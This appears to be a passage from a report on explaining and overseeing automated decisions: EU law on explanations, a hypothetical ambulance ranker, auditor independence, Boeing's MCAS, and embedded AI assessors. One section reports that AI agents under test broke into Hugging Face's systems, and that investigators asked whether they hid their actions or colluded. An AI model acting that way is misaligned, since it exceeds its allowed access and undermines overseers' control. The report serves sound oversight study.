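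An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had assessed her, it sent her a score, said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. But the information she received showed her to have very good credit, so it apparently did not describe the assessment behind the refusal.

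In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna had to enforce the ruling but refused, although the company had added nothing to its explanation. CK sued again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. These items included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also included a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

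The CJEU set a different standard, under which an organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that she can understand which of her data the organisation used and contest the decision. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the organisation can't use the calculation's complexity as an excuse. A national court may accept a counterfactual as clear enough.

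For an overseer of AI systems, the most important word in that standard is "actually". Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the unfavourable result, and a clear account of a different calculation would not meet the standard. An ambulance service in the same position would have to explain the version of the ranker that was running when the patient called.

The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally let a company refuse access to protect a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must now give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

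This prevents a company from judging its own claim. However, the person may have to trust an official's reading of material she never sees, and the official needs enough expertise to notice an error. The process can also be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the CJEU's, and the court in Vienna still had to apply the answer. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that companies prepare a simple explanation in advance so that they might never have to disclose their algorithms. Such an explanation would also help most customers.

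### How far the ruling reaches

The GDPR binds public bodies as well as companies. An authority that uses software to refuse someone a service automatically would owe that person the same kind of explanation that Dun & Bradstreet owes CK.

If the ambulance service's dispatchers really decide, the ranking is not a solely automated decision and the ruling does not apply. But according to Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A patient's lawyer could argue that the same is true of the ranking if the log showed dispatchers accepting 99 rankings out of 100 within seconds. The service could reply that *SCHUFA* concerned contracts, and that dispatchers agree with the ranker because it is usually right.

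If the service lost that argument, it would have a bigger problem than writing letters. Article 22 generally forbids automated decisions based on health data without the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The service can't reasonably ask a caller in severe pain for consent, so it would need such a law.

The ruling does not cover police work against crime, which has its own data protection directive. It is also poorly suited to a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, who wants the car's behaviour explained, rather than a file about her.

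The woman with stomach pain has one right that does not depend on the dispatcher's role. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data, and the CJEU confirmed that this includes data the organisation generated itself, such as a score. She can therefore get her notes and her score of 0.21, and have any errors corrected.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as the ranker. The decision must have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, and that person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to prove the harm first. The deployer then owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main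 elements of the decision.

An ambulance service may not know enough about the model to write its answer alone. Günther and colleagues suggest that it could use the explanation cards they want providers to supply.

Article 86 excludes one entry on the Annex III list, the safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. A cyclist injured because AI-controlled traffic lights changed too early would have no right to an explanation under it. Lawmakers may have thought that such systems rarely make decisions about a particular person, or that details could help a saboteur. Neither reason seems strong after an injury, because the operator could explain what happened at one junction without publishing the design. The article also leaves out AI that is high-risk only as part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, and it allows further exceptions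 in EU or national law.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones | Those a deployer bases on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| Who must answer | Whoever controls the data, including a scoring company | The deployer |
| What the person learns | The procedure and principles actually applied, plus a copy of her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
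| Right to contest | Human intervention and a chance to object, at least where the decision rests on a contract or consent | None in the article itself |
| In force | Since 2018 | Since 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably of no use before 2 December 2027 |

Where the two overlap, Article 86 applies only if other EU law does not already give the person this right.

The 2026 amendments made the starting date unclear. Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts shows no change to Article 86. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but does not mention the article. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date did not move. The better argument is that no system on the list is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules apply, although a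 patient could argue that she already has the right because the ranker is on the list. If a public service is already using the ranker when those rules start to apply, the exemption for older systems may delay the duty until August 2030.

The CJEU has received questions about Article 86. In one case, a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he objected to its automatic calculation of fees (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies a second case and argues that neither can succeed under Article 86 yet.

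Enforcement may be weak even after the starting date. The Act sets maximum fines for breaches of certain duties, and Article 86 is not among them, although member states must provide penalties for any breach. From December 2027, Article 26 will at least require deployers to tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. Few people would otherwise know to ask for an explanation.

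The GDPR may change as well. EU governments agreed their position on a set of amendments on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so for now the law that the CJEU ruled on is unchanged. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the European Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used their right of access to personal data to defend their rights as workers. Patients rely on the same right, so any limits on it would affect them too.

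### Three answers to one patient

Suppose the woman writes to the ambulance service to ask why it did not give her priority. The service could send this:

> Our system prioritises patients by clinical need and available resources. Your call received the appropriate priority. We cannot give further details because the software is commercially confidential.

It could also send her the output of an explanation method:

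> Average score 0.40. Normal breathing −0.14. "Cramps" −0.06. "Stomach" −0.03. Age 71 +0.05. All other inputs −0.01. Your score 0.21.

A more useful letter would take some work:

> At 19:42 on 14 January, our software compared you with four other waiting patients and placed you third. It estimates who most needs an ambulance, using the records of earlier patients. A dispatcher accepted the ranking 75 seconds later and noted no sign that you were getting worse. The first two ambulances went to the patients above you, and yours arrived at 20:32. The software used your age, the call-taker's notes and the answers to our standard questions, and we enclose a copy of these. Your normal breathing and the word "cramps" lowered your score most. The call-taker did not ask whether you had fainted, and the dispatcher's screen showed that this answer was missing. When we reran the same version of the software,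 "yes" put you first and "no" left you third. Please tell us if you had fainted, or if anything in the record is wrong. The ranking does not prove how ill you were, and we do not yet know whether an earlier ambulance would have prevented your injury. Dr Lind, who was not on duty that evening, will review the decision if you call the number below. You can bring an adviser. You can also complain to the data protection authority or take legal advice.

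The CJEU's ruling is a sensible standard for all three, even if dispatchers really decide and it does not bind the service.

| Test | First answer | List of weights | Full letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she tell which of her data the service used? | No | Only in part | Yes, with a copy |
| Does she learn the procedure and principles actually applied? | No | No, since the list leaves out the dispatcher and the software's aim | Yes, in outline |
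| Is it concise and intelligible? | Concise but empty | Short, but meaningless to most patients | Yes |
| Can she contest the decision? | No | Only with an expert's help | Yes, by correcting a fact or asking for a review |
| Does the service handle secrecy properly? | No, since it shows the material to nobody | It makes no claim of secrecy | It has no need to claim secrecy |

A bank's counterfactual can show a refused borrower how much more to save before applying again. The woman can't repeat that evening, so she can only use the counterfactual in the full letter to check whether the alternative was in fact true. "You would have been first if you were 85" might be just as accurate, but it would give her nothing to correct. It could still matter to someone who suspected age discrimination. To rule out cherry-picking, the service should commit in advance to reporting missing or disputed answers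 first.

Her place in the queue also depended on four other patients, whose notes the service can't send her. If she doubts that two of them were more urgent, the authority or a court can examine their records for her under the CJEU's procedure.

Without the sentence about the dispatcher's screen, the person affected would not learn that someone had a reason to doubt her score, which is among the most important facts about the decision. The service's lawyers may want to delete the sentence because it could help her sue.

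### Faults that one patient cannot see

Even the full letter covers only one ranking. Suppose, as in the audit example, that the ranker misses 10% of seriously ill patients in the larger language group and 15% in the smaller one. For every 100 seriously ill patients in the smaller group, it misses five more than it would at the larger group's rate. A patient it missed cannot learn from any letter whether she is one of those five. Comparing 50 letters would not reveal the gap either, because they don't show how many patients the ranker placed correctly.

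A right to ask also creates work for people who are ill or grieving. Callers who speak little of the language are probably the least likely to write. Mansi and colleagues cite research suggesting that fear, a sense of obligation or mistrust of human institutions can lead people to accept an AI system's decisions too readily. Complaints may therefore be rarest where the ranker does worst. Mansi and colleagues add that an explanation can become a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into acting against their own interests. For example, a reassuring letter might persuade a patient to drop a good claim.

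Callers could also exploit what they learn. If word spreads that a faint puts a patient first, some people will report one that never happened, and each false report will delay someone else in the queue. But people can exaggerate to a human dispatcher too. Ambulance crews record what they find, so the service can watch for a rise in reported faints that crews do not confirm. It can also send details to the patients concerned instead of publishing them.

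These are good reasons not to rely on individual requests alone. They are not reasons to abolish the right, because the woman may be the only person who knows that she fainted. Other people can take on much of the remaining work:

- *Complaints by anyone.* Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. A patients' association could submit 50 cases at once. The authority must take complaints into account in its inspections, but the article does not promise any patient a remedy.
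- *Representatives.* The GDPR lets a person authorise a suitable non-profit organisation to complain or sue on her behalf.
- *Collective lawsuits.* Since 27 July 2026, the AI Act has been among the laws that approved organisations can enforce in court for groups of consumers. These lawsuits are against traders, so a free public ambulance service may fall outside them.

None of these replaces an audit that compares error rates between groups, but complaints can help an auditor decide where to look. If the answer about fainting was missing for 12 of the 50 patients, she can search the log for every call with the same gap and rerun the rankings. The service should then write to the patients whose place might have changed, including those who never complained.

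## Dividing oversight among institutions

Governments can divide oversight among several kinds of institution. An auditor who finds that several patients dropped down the queue because one question was not asked can tell the ambulance service, but usually cannot make the provider repair the ranking system. A regulator may have the power to order a repair but have no staff who can judge the evidence.

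| Body | Powers | Skills | Independence | Funding | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator, such as an aviation authority | Approves, restricts or withdraws systems | Knows the hazards of its field, but often has few AI specialists | Separate from industry, though it deals with the same firms for years | Taxes or industry fees | Relies on firms to explain their own technology |
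| Central AI authority, such as the EU's AI Office | Demands evidence and imposes fines in many sectors | Knows models better than ambulances or aircraft | Politicians control its budget and priorities | Mostly taxes | Misses hazards that a specialist would know |
| Paid outside assessor | Only those in the contract or the law | Can be highly specialised | Weak if the company chooses and pays it | Fees | Goes easy on a client to keep it |
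| Accident board | Compels evidence and recommends changes, but cannot order them | Good at reconstructing events | Strong, since it approved nothing and has no rules to defend | Taxes | Arrives after the harm, and others ignore its advice |
| Assessor inside a company | Sees internal material, but cannot stop a release | Knows the most advanced models | Needs the company's permission to stay | Often donations, with free computing from the company | Accepts narrow questions or heavy redaction |
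| Court-appointed expert | Examines what the judge allows | Varies with who is available | Owes a duty to the court, not to either side | The parties or the court | Starts late and sees only one dispute |

Judges seldom appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed American federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993 and found that only about a fifth had ever done so. Court-appointed experts can help when the two sides' witnesses contradict each other, but they cannot replace routine checks.

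### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential for pollution. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative on 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.

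Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than fairness, but a second auditor could rerun a sample of the ranker's calls.

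Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for audits of leading AI companies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A health ministry could apply the Gujarat method to ambulance software by charging providers a levy, assigning accredited auditors from a list and paying for repeat audits. This would be difficult at first, because few auditors understand both trained models and emergency dispatch.

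### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators that lack staff sometimes let a company's employees do part of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from one sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and was not a machine-learned model.

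Boeing paid the delegates who made certification findings for the FAA. According to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. At least four delegates knew of the test, and none told the FAA. In 2013 a delegate agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system. Boeing staff had noted that presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

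In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser on the tail about four times as far. FAA flight-test staff knew of this, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general they did not. The inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An international panel of aviation authorities had already found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

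Delegation has a reasonable defence. A regulator could hardly employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and a committee that the transportation secretary had appointed supported the system in January 2020. Congress kept it but changed the terms that December:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that change the flight path without a pilot's command.
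- The FAA approves individual delegates, who may speak to it directly.
- Managers who put improper pressure on delegates can face fines.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a new critical feature before it delegates findings on that feature.

An expert panel set up under the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegates had made retaliation harder but not impossible.

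The problem with MCAS was that the people who needed an accurate description of it did not receive one, or did not receive the update, even though engineers could read the software's rules. The ranker's provider will have more freedom than Boeing did, because under the AI Act its staff will assess their own product without acting for any regulator. The ambulance service can reduce the risk by requiring the provider to report every change that gives the ranker more influence, such as letting it send an ambulance by itself, even if the provider considers the change minor.

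### When a supplier holds the evidence

Unlike Boeing, which had the evidence about MCAS, an AI provider may not have the evidence about its own product. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often cannot reconstruct it. Business software may log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds that shaped the result.

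Suppose the ranker's provider rents a language model from a large AI company to shorten call-takers' notes before the ranker scores them. The AI company updates the model, and the summaries start to leave out fainting. The ambulance service must answer to patients, but it has only the original notes and the scores. The provider has the prompt and perhaps the summaries. Only the AI company knows what changed, and it has no contract with the service.

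| Gap | Contract term | Legal power if the contract fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which version ran | Log the version, prompt, settings and summary for every ranking, and give the service a copy | Minimum contents for logs |
| A supplier changes its model without warning | Fix the version, with 60 days' notice and a new test before any change | Order to suspend use until someone has tested the new version |
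| A supplier deletes the old version | Keep it in working order for as long as patients can sue, or deposit it with a third party | Order to preserve evidence, binding on every firm in the chain |
| The auditor can't get past the provider | Put the same duty to give access into every subcontract | Power to demand evidence directly from suppliers |
| One customer finds a fault and others don't hear of it | Report known faults to suppliers and customers within days | Duty to tell an authority that can warn other users |

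Article 25 of the AI Act will require a written agreement under which suppliers give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs to comply. This agreement is for the provider's benefit, so the ambulance service still has to secure its own rights by contract. Before signing, the service could chart each group's responsibility at every stage of the system's life, as Kim and colleagues do in their assurance framework. If it adds its suppliers to the chart, it can see which tasks nobody has accepted.

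A single ambulance service has little power to dictate terms to a large AI company. Several services could buy together, or a service could use a model it can download and keep. That model might write worse summaries, so the service should measure their quality before choosing it. A national regulator may also struggle to enforce an order against a foreign supplier.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

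Outside investigators without legal powers must negotiate for evidence after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

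Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
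6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A regulator deciding whether such tests could safely continue would need to know all three. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB could examine Uber's management as well as its car.

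The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

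The inquiry improved because the researchers reported gaps and OpenAI responded. It was originally planned for two days, and the first records covered about 285 agent runs. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and eventually brought the total to about 1,300 runs. To test whether this was enough, the researchers took 100 random messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the senders in the records. They concluded that the records included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

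The researchers, who worked by invitation, also disclosed a worry that their report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate. This affected some of their choices in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. A public investigator who can compel evidence has less reason to worry about future invitations. But the investigator would need funding for computing, since the researchers took no fee yet used roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

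OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. California's rules for advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Goyal and colleagues explain that these rules cover only narrowly defined critical incidents, such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that arise from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

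### Assessors inside AI companies

Some AI companies now let outside assessors in before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

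OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

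| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, on a continuing basis | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A few models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and records |
| What the company can remove | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
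| Further limit on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions |

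Embedded assessors can find faults and disagree with their hosts. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

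Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind such judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. An earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. Those reviewers had relied only on the company's internal risk report. Deeper access gives assessors better evidence, but more of it is likely to be secret.

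Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. METR disclosed the social ties itself, and a rule against all such ties might exclude many of the people who understand the models best. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

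This arrangement is less necessary for a public service than for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most advanced general-purpose models. Much of the risk at such a company arises during training and internal use, which customers cannot observe, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. An ambulance service has its own log and its patients' outcomes, and it can refuse to buy the system. If its ranker contains a frontier model, an assessor inside the developer may learn whether that model deceives its makers. But the assessor will probably not test whether the model understands a frightened caller with a strong accent, so the service still has to test that itself.

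### Do audit mandates work?

Some of the best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from New York City, though it concerns hiring rather than safety. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

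The missing audits do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that a person still had enough say in the decision for the law not to apply. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true of a given employer, so an employer had a good chance of avoiding scrutiny by deciding that the law did not cover it.

The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

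Neither study measured whether the audits made hiring fairer. The Gujarat experiment gives better evidence of a benefit, because the researchers measured the factories' pollution as well as the auditors' honesty. A regulator of public services could improve on New York's approach by keeping a register of every safety-critical AI system in use. It could then see which audits were missing and repeat some of the completed ones.

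Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for both approving self-driving vehicles in advance and investigating incidents involving them. Inspectors will have powers to obtain evidence, and their purpose is to reduce future harm rather than assign blame. The government aims to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works. The transport secretary will both authorise the vehicles and appoint the inspectors, so inspectors may have to criticise a decision by the minister who appointed them. Britain's rail accident investigators also belong to the transport department but work independently, so the arrangement can succeed if inspectors control their own investigations.

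### Specialist or central oversight?

A health regulator knows how an ambulance queue works, and an aviation regulator knows how pilots respond to alarms. A central authority, by contrast, can afford specialists whom few sector regulators could recruit, and it may notice when a hospital, a police force and an ambulance service are using the same faulty model. It can also set one format for logs and incident reports.

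Each AI system should have one lead regulator from its own sector, with the authority to stop the system's use. A central body should supply technical staff, testing equipment and a shared database of incidents. If both have powers over the same system, they should agree in writing who acts first when someone reports a fault. Putting all oversight in one body would not ensure that its teams share information. At the FAA, flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS while some of their colleagues did not.

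A central authority also needs people to bring it evidence. The European Commission is drafting procedures for how the AI Office will take enforcement action against AI systems, and Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommends stronger protection for third parties who provide information. A supplier that reports a dangerous ranker risks losing a customer, so this protection matters most when several companies in a supply chain each hold part of the evidence.

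### What to publish

Publication lets other experts find mistakes, warns other users and makes it harder for a regulator to ignore a problem. But it can also expose patients' records, help attackers or reveal a company's methods to its rivals. Staff may be less frank with an accident investigator if they expect their words to be published.

Most of these dangers concern particular details, so they rarely justify keeping a whole report secret. An audit of the ranker can give error rates by group, the version tested, the limits on access and the repairs required without including any patient's notes. If the auditor finds a way to manipulate the rankings, she can delay publishing the method until the provider has fixed the fault.

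Someone outside the company should still read the material withheld from the public. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question OpenAI's executives but is not a public regulator. For a safety-critical public service, the complete report should go to the lead regulator. The public version should mark and explain every redaction and indicate whether any conclusion depends on the missing material. The regulator can then order the company to restore anything it removed only to avoid embarrassment.
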